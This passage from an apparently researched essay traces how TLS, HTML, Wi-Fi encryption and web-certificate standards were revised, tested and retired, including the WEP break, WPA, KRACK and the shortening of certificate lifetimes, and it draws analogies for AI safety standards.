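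Even TLS 1.2 fails for one or two users in a hundred, so the relevant figure is the difference between columns. That difference varied considerably with who took part and how the experimenters counted. In an October 2017 email to the working group, Rescorla put the extra failures at about 3.4 percent for Chrome, 1.5 percent for Firefox and almost zero for Facebook.

The group could have told browsers to retry with TLS 1.2 whenever TLS 1.3 failed. Browsers had done this during earlier upgrades, with bad results, because an attacker on the network can fake a failure to force them back to the older version. The alternative was to disguise the new protocol. Engineers at Google and Facebook ran separate experiments and arrived at the same set of changes. Without altering the encryption, they put back the useless fields, filled some of them with dummy values and made the opening of a TLS 1.3 connection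 look like TLS 1.2 resuming an earlier session. In a resumed session the server does not send its certificate in the open, so a middlebox that watches for one does not treat its absence as an error.

Rescorla then tested the disguise on a 2 percent sample of Firefox Beta users with American English settings. Each browser tried TLS 1.2, draft 18 and the altered version five times each in random order, and Rescorla counted a version as working if any of its five attempts succeeded. About 160,800 browsers finished the experiment. Draft 18 failed significantly more often than TLS 1.2, but the altered version did not. Rescorla lists the same number of successes for draft 18 and the altered version, which must be a slip, but it hardly affects the rates. The comparison between versions is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the sample probably included few of the offices where middleboxes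 are most common, and counting the best of five attempts hides intermittent faults.

The working group had already met in Singapore on 16 November 2017. The minutes (Salz, 2017, in *IETF 100*) record "strong consensus (via hum)" for the changes, which went into draft 22. In December, Chrome turned on the equivalent of draft 22 for 95 percent of the users of its latest regular release.

That larger trial revealed more faults. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, described Canon printers whose settings page stopped loading. The printers contained an old encryption library that used extension number 40 for an experimental extension, while TLS 1.3 used the same number for an essential one. Benjamin's team bought a printer to check. Canon was preparing an update, but few people update their printers, so Benjamin suggested that the working group choose another number, which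 it did in the next draft. Benjamin also identified a Cisco security device and an antivirus program as sources of trouble. Google had previously avoided naming products in public, but other companies were about to turn on TLS 1.3 and needed to know which products had problems with it.

Chrome made TLS 1.3 the default in version 65, and Firefox did the same in version 60. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found that the share of its connections using TLS 1.3 rose from 0.06 percent in December 2017 to between 5 and 6 percent by May 2018.

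Nobody could have found these faults by reading the draft more carefully, since the text was correct and the faults were in other people's equipment. But live testing was slow. Nine months passed between the first bad results and the agreement in Singapore, partly because a new variant can take a whole browser release cycle, often months, to reach the affected users. Live testing also depended on a few companies that controlled both widely used browsers and popular websites and were willing to share their failure rates with competitors.

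### GREASE

Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compares the version field to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. A protocol may allow new values, but if none ever arrive, some programmer will write software that rejects them. The mistake spreads because the software works with everything that exists today.

*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020, RFC 8701) describes a remedy that reserves a few values that will never mean anything, such as 0A0A, 1A1A and so on up to FAFA. A browser picks some of them at random and adds them to its lists of versions, encryption methods and extensions. A correctly written server ignores them, but a faulty one drops the connection. Its developer then finds out within days, before thousands of customers have installed the software.

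A browser should choose its GREASE values at random, so that programmers learn to ignore every unknown value instead of making an exception for one. But Benjamin suggests that a browser could keep the same values for a while, for example for one software release. If the values changed with every connection, a faulty server might fail only some of the time, and an automatic second attempt would hide the problem. For the same reason, a browser should not retry with GREASE switched off.

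GREASE would not have caught the fault in the printers, which ignored most unknown extensions and failed only on number 40. Benjamin designed GREASE mainly for servers and browsers, so middleboxes can still come to depend on parts of a connection that it does not vary.

Procedures can fail from disuse in a similar way. A standards body might write an emergency procedure for changing a safety standard and then not need it for five years. By then, auditors and companies may have arranged their work as if the text changed only on schedule. The body could send a small, harmless change through the emergency procedure once a year to learn who does not receive it or cannot act on it in time.

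### Twenty-two years of TLS 1.0

The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999, version 1.1 in 2006 and version 1.2 in 2008. It did not forbid the use of the first two until March 2021, in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021).

An old version that hardly anyone uses can still endanger people who have a newer one. In October 2014 the researcher Bodo Möller published an attack called POODLE on SSL 3, the predecessor of TLS 1.0. Few connections still used SSL 3, but when a connection failed, most browsers tried again with older and older versions, to cope with servers that mishandled version numbers. An attacker could interrupt the connection a few times until the browser fell back to SSL 3, and then read parts of the traffic. Browser makers soon removed SSL 3, but Sullivan notes that more than 10 percent of the sites in one survey still supported it three years later.

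TLS 1.0 was harder to remove. At the end of 2017, Sullivan estimated that a browser that dropped it would lock out around 10 percent of users. Meanwhile, its weaknesses were getting worse. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 both use SHA-1, which computes a short fingerprint of a message, to detect tampering with the opening of a connection. According to Moriarty and Farrell, defeating this check takes 2^77 operations, an enormous number but far below what cryptographers now consider safe. Neither version allows a stronger fingerprint there, so the only real fix is to move to a newer version.

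Over two decades, references to TLS 1.0 or 1.1 had also accumulated in other RFCs' rules for email, internet telephony and much else. Moriarty and Farrell had to update 84 RFCs and delete statements that TLS 1.0 was the most widely deployed version and would work with the most software.

By then the ban was mostly a formality. The main browser makers had announced in 2018 that they would drop both versions, and began doing so in 2020. Böck (2021) wrote in *IETF formally deprecates TLS 1.0 and 1.1* that the new RFC "merely codifies what is already widespread practice". Moriarty and Farrell had the more modest aim of giving developers an extra argument for removing old code. They admitted that some systems could not use anything newer and would stop working with software that followed the ban.

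The IETF can retire a standard by giving it the status "Historic", but the procedure has no deadline. TLS 1.1 formally made TLS 1.0 obsolete in 2006, but 1.0 stayed in use for more than a decade because nothing forced anyone to turn it off. An AI standard that introduced a stronger safeguard could have the same problem unless it also set a date after which the weaker one no longer counted toward compliance.

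### HTML has no editions

Two organisations used to publish competing specifications for HTML. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) issued numbered editions, such as HTML5 in 2014 and HTML 5.2 in 2017. The WHATWG, a group that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla now control, maintained a single "living standard" that its editors constantly revised. The W3C drew much of its material from the living standard, but the two specifications differed in places, and browser makers mostly followed the WHATWG's. In May 2019 the organisations agreed that the living standard would be the only HTML standard.

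A living standard has no freeze, so all the control lies in the conditions for accepting a change. Suppose a developer wants to add an attribute that tells the browser to load an image later. The developer proposes the new wording in public, and an editor checks it. Before the editor accepts a change like this, the WHATWG expects three things:

- At least two browser makers support it and none strongly objects.
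- Somebody has written tests for it that every browser can run.
- Somebody has filed a bug report with each browser that doesn't yet behave as the new text requires.

Once the editor accepts the change, the new text is online within minutes. Each browser's engineers then learn from the bug reports what they have to do. At 3GPP, by contrast, tests for a function can arrive years after the function itself.

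The first condition in effect gives browser makers control over the standard. This is reasonable for the web, because a feature that only one browser supports is of little use to people who write websites. The same condition would work badly for AI safety. If a new safeguard needed support from two leading developers and no strong objection from the others, the companies that had to pay for it could block it.

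Continuous editing also suits HTML because the main browsers update themselves every few weeks, so a correction to the standard can reach most users soon afterwards. Editors also avoid changes that would break existing pages. A phone's radio hardware can't change every month, so a living standard would make little sense for much of what 3GPP writes.

### A shared test suite and a yearly score

The tests go into web-platform-tests, a public collection of well over a million checks that the browser makers maintain together. Automated systems run it regularly on the main browsers and publish the results, so anyone can see which browser fails which test. A check might load a page with a badly closed tag and compare what the browser builds from it with what the specification requires. Strictly speaking, this is a conformance test, but when several browsers pass it, it also shows that a web page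 will behave the same way in all of them.

With so many tests, it is hard to know what to fix first. Since 2021 the browser makers and two consultancies have run a yearly project, called Interop since 2022. They invite proposals from the public, agree on a list of problem areas and select the tests that cover them. The list then stays largely fixed for the year while HTML itself keeps changing, though the organisers can correct a test that turns out to be wrong.

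Each browser gets a score for the share of tests it passes, and an overall score gives the share that all of them pass. The overall score can be much lower than the individual scores. If three browsers each pass 90 percent of the tests but fail different ones, only 70 percent of the tests pass in all three. During 2024 the overall score rose from less than 50 percent to about 95 percent.

An AI test on which every model scored 95 percent would be saturated. Interop's organisers want browsers to score that high, because it means the problems are nearly gone and the organisers can choose new ones for the next year. Changing the tests every year would be worth copying, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities would be a reason for alarm, and dropping the test would not remove the danger.

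### Who needs a fixed text

Companies that take part in the WHATWG promise not to charge for patents needed to implement HTML, and they can't judge what they are promising if the text changes every day. So the WHATWG publishes a snapshot, called a Review Draft, about every six months. The 2019 agreement also let the W3C endorse these snapshots as formal recommendations. The W3C endorsed the January 2020 snapshot in January 2021, after the editors had been changing the living text for another year.

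The WHATWG also keeps a copy of the text after every change, so readers can find out exactly what HTML required on a given day. This helps in a dispute about the past, but it helps less with a contract under which a product "must comply with the HTML standard", because the supplier can't know in advance what that will mean at delivery, and a test report is valid only for the date of the test.

Laws are even less able to rely on a standard that keeps changing. When a US federal agency writes an outside standard into a regulation, the regulation covers only the edition that the government approved. The 2017 rule on accessible technology for federal agencies, for instance, cites the 2008 version (2.0) of the W3C's guidelines for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The W3C published 2.1 in 2018 and 2.2 in 2023, but neither became part of the rule automatically. A regulator could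 instead cite whichever version is latest, but would then be letting a private organisation change the law.

A private gatekeeper has more freedom. Apple decides which browser engines may run on iPhones in the European Union, and requires other companies' engines to pass at least 90 percent of web-platform-tests. The tests change constantly, so the requirement stays current without anyone rewriting it. But an engine that passes today could fall below 90 percent after a few months of new tests, even if its developers broke nothing.

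## Wi-Fi encryption: an interim standard after WEP was broken

In August 2001 three cryptographers published a way to break the encryption on Wi-Fi networks. A better method existed only as a disputed draft. Unlike users during the trials of TLS 1.3, Wi-Fi users had no older, safer version to fall back on. The industry took the parts of the draft that would run on existing equipment and released them early as an interim standard.

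The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes 802.11, the technical standard for Wi-Fi, but does not test products. The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade association that manufacturers formed in 1999, owns the Wi-Fi trademark and certifies products that independent laboratories have found to work together.

### How the attack worked

WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy) was the encryption method in the original 802.11 standard of 1997. Everyone on a WEP network shares one secret key. The sender feeds the key into a cipher called RC4, which produces a stream of random-looking bytes, and combines the stream with the message. The same key always gives the same stream, which would help an eavesdropper, so WEP puts a three-byte number that changes from packet to packet in front of the secret key. The receiver needs this number too, so the sender sends it unencrypted.

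Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001), in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*, showed that some of these numbers leak information about the key. When one of them is used, an eavesdropper can guess a particular byte of the secret key from the first byte of the RC4 stream. The guess is right about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent by chance. The eavesdropper can work out the first byte of the stream because nearly every Wi-Fi packet begins with the same known text. After enough packets, the correct guess has come up more often than any other, and the eavesdropper moves on to the next byte of the key. A longer key hardly helps, because the work grows only in proportion to its length.

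The paper's abstract was circulating on a security mailing list by 3 August 2001. Three days later, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin reported in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP* (2001) that they had recovered the 128-bit key of a working network just by listening, with its administrator's permission. According to *Cipher attack delivers heavy blow to WLAN security*, a press report reposted by HITB, earlier attacks on WEP took between eight hours and several days and exposed only some of the data. An attacker with the key could read everything and join the network.

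### A replacement held up by votes

The IEEE had approved a project to improve Wi-Fi security, 802.11i, two months before the attack. The task group's members were slow to agree, according to a log of their meetings (IEEE, 2004). A draft needed 75 percent of the yes and no votes to advance. The first got 52 percent in May 2001, along with more than 1,000 comments. The second got about 45 percent in the preliminary count a year later. The third passed with 76 percent in the winter of 2002–03, but it also drew many comments, and the group had reached draft 10 by May 2004. The IEEE's standards board approved 802.11i on 24 June 2004, according to IEEE's *July 2004 Report* (2004).

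One long dispute was about how to use AES, the US government's new encryption standard. The draft used AES in a way that was subject to patent claims. Motions to switch to an alternative failed in January and March 2002, but the group approved the switch in July by 67 to 1. AES was too demanding for most of the Wi-Fi equipment already in use, so the dispute did not affect what its owners could do about WEP.

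### A fix for hardware already sold

The task group had seen early on that those owners needed something sooner. On 28 August 2001, less than four weeks after the attack became public, members meeting in Akron, Ohio, agreed unanimously in a straw poll that there would be a secure solution for existing hardware and that it would not wait for 802.11i. They started from WEP2, a modified WEP already in the draft. In November they renamed it the Temporal Key Integrity Protocol (TKIP), and by the end of January 2002 they had chosen its main new parts.

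TKIP still used RC4, since that was what the old equipment could run, but changed how the cipher was used:

- It mixes the secret key with the sender's address and a packet counter, so that every packet gets a very different key and the attack on WEP no longer works.
- The receiver checks the counter and rejects old packets that an attacker sends again.
- A short code called Michael, attached to each message, reveals tampering.

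Michael had to be simple enough for slow processors, so an attacker has a realistic chance of guessing a valid code. To compensate, the designers required any device that detects two forgeries within a minute to stop TKIP traffic for the next minute. This limits guesses, but it also lets an attacker interrupt the network. The group accepted these weaknesses because most users would otherwise have had to stay on WEP or buy new equipment.

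On 31 October 2002 the Wi-Fi Alliance announced that it would certify this part of the unfinished standard under the name Wi-Fi Protected Access, or WPA (press release reposted by Bell, 2002). WPA combined TKIP with the draft's methods for logging in and distributing keys. Griffith's *WPA*, a trade-press article from the time, explains that the Alliance left out the parts that needed new hardware or were not ready. Dennis Eaton, the Alliance's chairman, told Griffith that 802.11i was still about a year away and that this was "a little too long".

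The first products passed the tests in April 2003 (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2003), and WPA became mandatory for new certifications that September. After the IEEE finished 802.11i, the Alliance began certifying products for the full standard as WPA2. This certification was optional at first, but the Alliance later made it mandatory (Wi-Fi Alliance, *WPA2™ Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED™ Products*, 2006). Elapsed times in the table are counted from 3 August 2001.

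| Step | Date | Months after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| TKIP's main parts chosen | January 2002 | 6 |
| WPA announced | 31 October 2002 | 15 |
| First WPA products certified | 29 April 2003 | 21 |
| WPA required for certification | September 2003 | 25 |
| 802.11i approved | 24 June 2004 | 35 |
| First WPA2 products certified | 1 September 2004 | 37 |
| WPA2 required for certification | 13 March 2006 | 55 |

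Certified products with the interim fix therefore arrived 16 months before products with the full one. Nobody could be sure of that gain in advance. When the Wi-Fi Alliance announced WPA, the chair of the IEEE's Wi-Fi group expected 802.11i to be finished by mid-2003, which would have made WPA useful for only a few months. The full standard took a year longer. Even so, 21 months was a long time to leave a broken safeguard in place, particularly since the engineers had chosen the main parts of the fix after six months.

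### Why the certifier could move first

The Wi-Fi Alliance did not need 75 percent of the IEEE's voters to approve WPA, so it could use the text that was ready while the committee debated the rest. It still depended on the committee for the draft of TKIP, without which it would have had nothing to certify.

The Alliance had no legal power to make anyone adopt WPA, but buyers wanted its label. eWeek's *Wi-Fi Alliance to Promote WLAN Security* quotes the technology chief of a legal aid organisation in New York who looked for the Wi-Fi sticker to screen out products without WPA. Manufacturers had their own reason to move quickly. A marketing director at Texas Instruments, which made Wi-Fi chips, told Griffith that security was the biggest obstacle to adoption.

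A similar division of labour could help with AI safety standards. If a committee had agreed on a better test for one dangerous capability but was still arguing about thresholds, a separate certifier could start using the test. The incentives might be weaker, though. WPA helped manufacturers sell equipment to customers worried about their own data, but many of the people an AI safeguard protects are not the developer's customers.

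### WEP after its replacement

The Alliance's requirement covered only new products. Griffith reported that owners of older equipment would get WPA only if the manufacturer chose to write an upgrade and its chip supplier helped. Somebody then had to install the upgrade and change the settings on every device. One old laptop or printer that supported only WEP could keep a whole network on it.

Bittau, Handley and Lackey (2006), in *The Final Nail in WEP's Coffin*, surveyed networks in London and around Seattle almost five years after the attack. Among encrypted networks, 76 percent in London and 85 percent around Seattle used WEP. Only 4 percent in London and 1 percent around Seattle used the full 802.11i standard. The samples were 400 networks in London and 2,539 around Seattle, according to eWeek's *The Final Final Nail in WEPs Coffin*, and about half had no encryption, so roughly 40 percent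 of all the networks surveyed used WEP.

Surveys by the security company RSA appear to show that WEP was still spreading at that time. Dark Reading's *Researchers Put Nail in WEP's Coffin* reports RSA's figures for London, where 65 percent of all wireless networks used WEP in 2005 and 74 percent did in 2006. These figures are hard to reconcile with the other survey. RSA may have counted every encrypted network as WEP, in which case the rise could just mean that more people had turned on some kind of encryption.

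WEP did eventually become rare. A later survey found it on 19 percent of 106,874 hotspots in central London, according to Dark Reading's *'Warbiking' Experiment Exposes One In Four Hotspots Have Poor, Or No, Security*. In 2016 the security company Kaspersky found it on 2.7 percent of 31 million hotspots worldwide, according to ISPreview (2016).

WEP lasted longer in some places than in others. Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues (*In Numeris Veritas*, 2025) found it on 6.3 percent of 1,087 networks at industrial sites, 24 years after it was broken. They searched a crowdsourced database for network names containing words such as "Siemens" or "plant", so the sample may not be typical of industry. But factories often keep machines for decades, and replacing the Wi-Fi in one may mean replacing the machine.

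In 2005, two years after WPA went on sale, thieves got into the computer systems of the American retailer TJX, reportedly through a shop's Wi-Fi network that still used WEP. They went on to steal the details of at least 45 million payment cards.

The card industry set its own deadline, prohibiting WEP after 30 June 2010 wherever a business handled card data, according to a reply in Hayes's *PCI DSS*, a thread on an equipment maker's forum. Shops that needed to accept cards had to follow this rule even on their existing networks, which the Alliance's certification rules could not affect.

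### An end date that slipped

The Wi-Fi Alliance launched WPA without an end date. In February 2004, it told users in *Wi-Fi Protected Access Security Sees Strong Adoption* that they need not wait for WPA2. WPA2 became compulsory in 2006, but WPA2 products could still support TKIP, the older method. In 2008 researchers published a practical attack on TKIP that could decrypt short packets and forge a few new ones.

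A timetable finally appeared in 2010. Dark Reading's *Standards groups say WEP, TKIP will no longer be allowed* (2010) reported that new access points (the boxes that devices connect to) would lose TKIP from 2011 and WEP from 2013, and that other devices would lose each a year later. Jisc's *Advisory*, written for British universities, added that from January 2014 new access points could no longer offer "mixed mode", in which old devices use TKIP and newer ones use AES.

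The Alliance did not hold to all of this. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Removal of TKIP from Wi-Fi® Devices* (2015) described TKIP as a transitional mechanism that was no longer secure enough. But it still let certified products offer a TKIP-only setting outside the main menu, and it discouraged mixed mode without banning it. Mixed mode has a drawback even for people with new devices, because an access point must send broadcast messages in a form that the oldest device can read.

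*Open Challenges for Secure and Scalable Wi-Fi Connectivity in Rural Areas* (Astillo, Sengupta and Vanhoef, 2026) reports that TKIP was still supported by 19.6 percent of 2,620 networks in the Philippines and 13.2 percent of 6,464 in India, all recorded while driving around parts of the two countries. The paper suggests that people in rural areas may update their equipment less often. That can't be the whole explanation, since an earlier survey it cites found TKIP on 18 to 54 percent of networks in various European countries in 2019.

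WPA had no time limit like the six-year one on ISO's Publicly Available Specifications. An interim AI safeguard could have one from the start, so that it would lapse unless the standards body decided to extend it. The experience with TKIP suggests that the body would also need to resist pressure from users of old equipment when the date came.

Old protocols are easier to ban where no existing equipment depends on them. CWNP's *Watch Out! It's Now Obsolete* explains that when the IEEE drafted rules for Wi-Fi in the newly opened 6 GHz radio band, it barred both WEP and TKIP. No one owned a device that used the band yet, so the ban didn't disconnect any users.

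### KRACK and WPA3

In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef published an attack on WPA2 called KRACK. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to set up a fresh key. If the access point gets no reply to its third message, it sends the message again, and the device reinstalls the same key and restarts its packet counter. An attacker could force this, making the device encrypt different packets with the same keystream, and could then decrypt some of them.

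The fault was in the WPA2 specification itself, so products that followed it correctly were vulnerable, as the University of Tartu's *Security of wireless networks* explains. But the fix only required a device to refuse to reinstall a key it was already using, and a patched device still worked with an unpatched access point. Vanhoef had warned manufacturers privately that summer, and some had patches ready when the attack became public.

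This was much easier to fix than WEP, which needed new functions, not just a correction. The fix would probably have passed 3GPP's test for an essential correction. How fast a standards body can respond therefore depends a good deal on whether the safeguard's basic design survives the attack. Even so, a patch helped only if the manufacturer still issued updates for the device and the owner installed them.

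The Wi-Fi Alliance announced WPA3 in January 2018. Its main improvement is better protection against password guessing. An attacker who records a device joining a WPA2 network can then test millions of guesses offline, but with WPA3 each guess requires a new exchange with the network. The Alliance now advises people to buy only devices that support WPA3. Kampourakis and colleagues found WPA3 on 1.9 percent of the industrial networks they studied, a smaller share than still used WEP.

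### Certifying against a draft

The Alliance later certified products before a standard was final even when there was no emergency. By 2006 manufacturers were selling equipment based on drafts of 802.11n, a faster version of Wi-Fi, and products from different companies often did not work well together. That August the Alliance announced that it would certify "pre-standard" products the following year, according to a headline in its *Press Releases*. It began certifying them in June 2007, using the second draft, and the IEEE approved the final standard in September 2009.

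Buyers got interoperable products two years earlier, and the final standard remained compatible with them. But early certification also limited the IEEE, which could hardly make a change that would break millions of certified products. Certifying against a draft effectively freezes the parts tested, even without a committee vote.

AI evaluations would face a looser technical constraint, since replacing a draft test with a better one does not make anyone's hardware useless. The difficulty would be comparing results, because a model that passed the draft test might fail the final one. The certifier would have to decide in advance whether an early certificate stayed valid or the developer had to test again.

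## Web certificates: rules with dates, enforced by browsers

The Wi-Fi Alliance could withhold its label from new products but could do little about old ones. Browser makers have far more power over the organisations that issue web certificates, because a certificate is useless if browsers reject it. The rules change every few weeks, and many have their own deadlines.

### Why a careless authority endangers strangers

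A web certificate is a file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a cryptographic key. When a browser opens a TLS connection, the website sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key. Without this step, the browser might set up an encrypted connection to an impostor.

A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls the domain name, for instance by asking the applicant to post a random code at a certain address on the site, and then signs the certificate. Every browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, and in general any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any domain. A bank that chooses a careful authority can therefore still be harmed by a careless one that neither the bank nor its customers have heard of. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created a certificate for Google's domains. Somebody then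 used the certificate to spy on people in Iran.

Web certificate rules resemble AI safety standards more than compatibility standards do. The owner of a phone that can't connect notices and complains. But if a certificate authority skips a check, the certificate still works and the customer is satisfied, while the risk falls on people who visit the site.

### A rulebook with a calendar in it

Certificate authorities and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation. Their first Baseline Requirements took effect on 1 July 2012, as the CA/Browser Forum (2011) had announced. The version history in the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) lists 110 numbered versions up to August 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Most versions contain the changes from a single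 vote.

To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers. It also needs at least a week of discussion, a week of voting and a 30-day review for patent claims. A simple change can therefore go from proposal to published rule in a little over six weeks.

Authorities don't always have to comply with a change as soon as it is published. The history gives separate dates for the adoption of a change and for its effect. In March 2017, for example, members voted to limit certificates to 825 days, but the limit applied only from March 2018. A second table lists upcoming deadlines for each rule. Eleven entries share the date 15 March 2026, although they came from at least four ballots. Shared dates give authorities some of the convenience of a numbered release, since they can prepare several changes together, while the Forum can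 still vote on each change when it is ready.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* state that the rules bind nobody until browser makers adopt and enforce them. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which certificate authorities their software trusts, and each can add its own rules. Authorities must pass an independent audit every year. Since March 2025 they have also had to run an automated check on each certificate before issuing it. Certificates go into public logs, so outsiders can look for violations without waiting for an auditor.

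### From five years to 47 days

The first Baseline Requirements allowed certificates to last 60 months, which was later cut to 39. Browser makers wanted much shorter lifetimes, but the authorities' customers disliked replacing certificates. A proposal to shorten lifetimes failed in February 2017. Hall (2017), in *Voting results on Ballot 185*, recorded 24 authorities against it and one in favour, with the browser makers split two to two. The 825-day limit followed as a compromise. In September 2019 a proposal for a limit of roughly one year also failed, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). All seven browser makers supported it, but the authorities voted 20 to 11 against.

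Five months later Apple imposed the limit on its own. Entrust (2020), one of the authorities that had voted no, reported that Safari would reject any certificate issued from 1 September 2020 with a lifetime of more than 398 days. Authorities would have struggled to sell certificates that didn't work on iPhones, so they complied. The Forum changed its rules that summer in a ballot called "Browser Alignment".

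The next reduction passed in April 2025. The authorities voted 25 to 0 for it, with five abstentions, and the browser makers voted 4 to 0, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Some authorities may have concluded from the events of 2020 that there was little point in voting no. The ballot also shortened how long an authority can reuse an earlier check that a customer controls a domain. All figures in the table are maximums in days.

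| Certificates issued | Lifetime | Reuse of a domain check | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 | 398 | 796 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 | 10 | 57 |

The sum matters because someone who takes over a website for a single day can pass the domain check that day, request a new certificate on the last day the check still counts, and use that certificate for its full lifetime. Under the old rules, one day's access could allow more than two years of impersonation, but from 2029 it will allow at most eight or nine weeks.

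The ballot gives several other reasons for shorter lifetimes. A certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, and it can become outdated when a domain changes hands. Authorities also make mistakes, and shorter lifetimes limit how long faulty certificates stay in use. An authority can revoke a certificate early, but the systems for notifying browsers are slow, unreliable and sometimes bad for privacy. Expiry dates need no such system, because the browser only has to check the date. Frequent replacement also makes it easier to drop a weak algorithm quickly.

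Several participants thought 47 days went too far. After Wilson (2025) opened the debate on Apple's behalf in *Discussion Period Begins*, Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the Greek authority HARICA replied that it could support 100 days, but only from 2030. He doubted that enough domains change owners each year to justify the cost, and warned that authorities and public logs would have to handle about eight times as many certificates. Some schools, government agencies and small businesses also had old systems that could not replace certificates automatically. Wendy Brown, another participant, pointed out that many organisations forbid changes to their systems at certain times of year, which is easier to work around when certificates last 90 days than when they last 45. According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, feared that some websites would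 give up encryption.

Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates automatically, answered that a site with automatic renewal only has to run the same program more often. That is true, but it doesn't help the sites Zacharopoulos was worried about. When Zacharopoulos asked browser makers to offer website owners an incentive, Mike Shaver suggested, half joking, "your certificates are still honoured after these dates". The objections had some effect. By the time of the vote, the 47-day step had moved from 2028, the year given in Zacharopoulos's email, to 2029, and HARICA voted yes.

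### Three steps announced at once

The ballot took effect in May 2025, ten months before the first reduction and almost four years before the last. Its proposers admitted they could not foresee every consequence and argued that a long schedule would leave time to find problems and change course.

A schedule also changes how website owners respond to its first step. Someone can still replace 200-day certificates by hand twice a year, so a company that knew only about that step might assign the job to an employee and then need a better solution a year later. Knowing that it will need about eight replacements a year from 2029 gives the company good reason to pay for automation now.

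Certificate authorities seem to have managed the first step without much difficulty. SSL.com switched to 198-day certificates on 11 March 2026, four days early, according to its updated page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. It still sells certificates by the year. In the summer of 2026, the Forum's rules still had the same dates for the later steps.

It is too early to tell for website owners. A 200-day certificate issued on the first day of the new rule expired around 1 October 2026, while a 398-day certificate issued the day before will last until April 2027. The limit for new certificates will have fallen to 100 days by then, so some owners will go straight from replacing certificates once a year to replacing them four times a year.

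An AI safety standard could use the same method where the direction of change is clear, for example by requiring tests every six months at first and every three months later. A schedule would help much less with a dangerous capability that nobody expected.

### Retiring SHA-1

An authority signs only a certificate's fingerprint, and for years most authorities computed it with SHA-1, the algorithm that also weakened TLS 1.0. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same fingerprint, an authority's signature on the harmless one is also valid for the other. By 2014 SHA-1 was looking weak, and several browser makers had announced that they would stop accepting it. That October, members of the CA/Browser Forum voted 27 to 1 to ban new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, according to *Ballot 118* (2014).

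Less than three months before the deadline, Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, asked for another year. In *Ballot 152*, Andrews (2015) explained that a few very large customers had thousands of certificates to replace and did not allow changes at the end of the year. CIO's *Mozilla mulls early cutoff for SHA-1 digital certificates* reports that Symantec withdrew the proposal after researchers showed that attacks on SHA-1 were becoming cheaper than expected.

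In February 2016, after the deadline had passed, the payment company Worldpay found that many of its card terminals still needed SHA-1. It asked for an exception less than two weeks before it needed the certificates. Mozilla agreed, on condition that the process was public and only helped Worldpay move to the newer algorithm. Ayer (2016) objected that other companies would expect the same treatment and stop taking deadlines seriously. Brian Smith, a former Mozilla employee quoted by SecurityWeek, thought Mozilla had made it profitable for certificate authorities to work against its security policies.

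More requests followed, though these companies might have asked anyway. First Data, another payment company, had 300,000 devices that needed SHA-1. In October 2016 Mozilla allowed it certificates that expired by the end of the year, and Markham (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*, gave moral hazard and fairness to other companies as reasons for the short limit. Symantec's representative, Coclin (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*, used an earlier exception to argue for a longer one, replying that TSYS, a smaller competitor, had been given until February. But refusing would have stopped shops from taking card payments, and the shops had not caused the problem.

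The deadline worked for the public web. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) reports that SHA-1's share of use fell from 3.5 percent in May 2016 to 0.8 percent in October. Researchers demonstrated the first collision, two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, in February 2017, more than a year after the ban on new SHA-1 certificates, a head start that owners of WEP networks did not have.

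Some authorities broke the rule. WoSign, a Chinese authority that had voted for the ban, backdated SHA-1 certificates so they appeared to meet the deadline, and browser makers later stopped trusting it. Authorities took another decade to deal with the uses of SHA-1 signatures that the ban did not cover, voting 26 to 0 in January 2026 to end them (Zacharopoulos, 2026, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097*). Dickson (2026), in *Voting Period Begins*, noted that some authorities still had valid SHA-1-signed intermediate certificates, which they use to sign other certificates. They had to revoke these by 15 September 2026.

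### How an authority loses trust

A browser maker's strongest sanction is to remove an authority from its list. Removing a large authority overnight would break many innocent websites, so browser makers have learned to do it in stages.

In January 2017 someone posted evidence of questionable Symantec certificates to a public Mozilla forum. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems there. After months of public debate, Google settled on a plan at the end of July:

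- From 1 December 2017, new certificates from Symantec's old systems would not be trusted.
- In April 2018, Chrome 66 would reject certificates issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest.
- In October 2018, Chrome 70 would reject the rest.

Chrome began warning web developers in October 2017. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) let companies postpone the change on their own computers until January 2019. Website owners had almost 15 months between the plan and the final step. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert rather than rebuild it.

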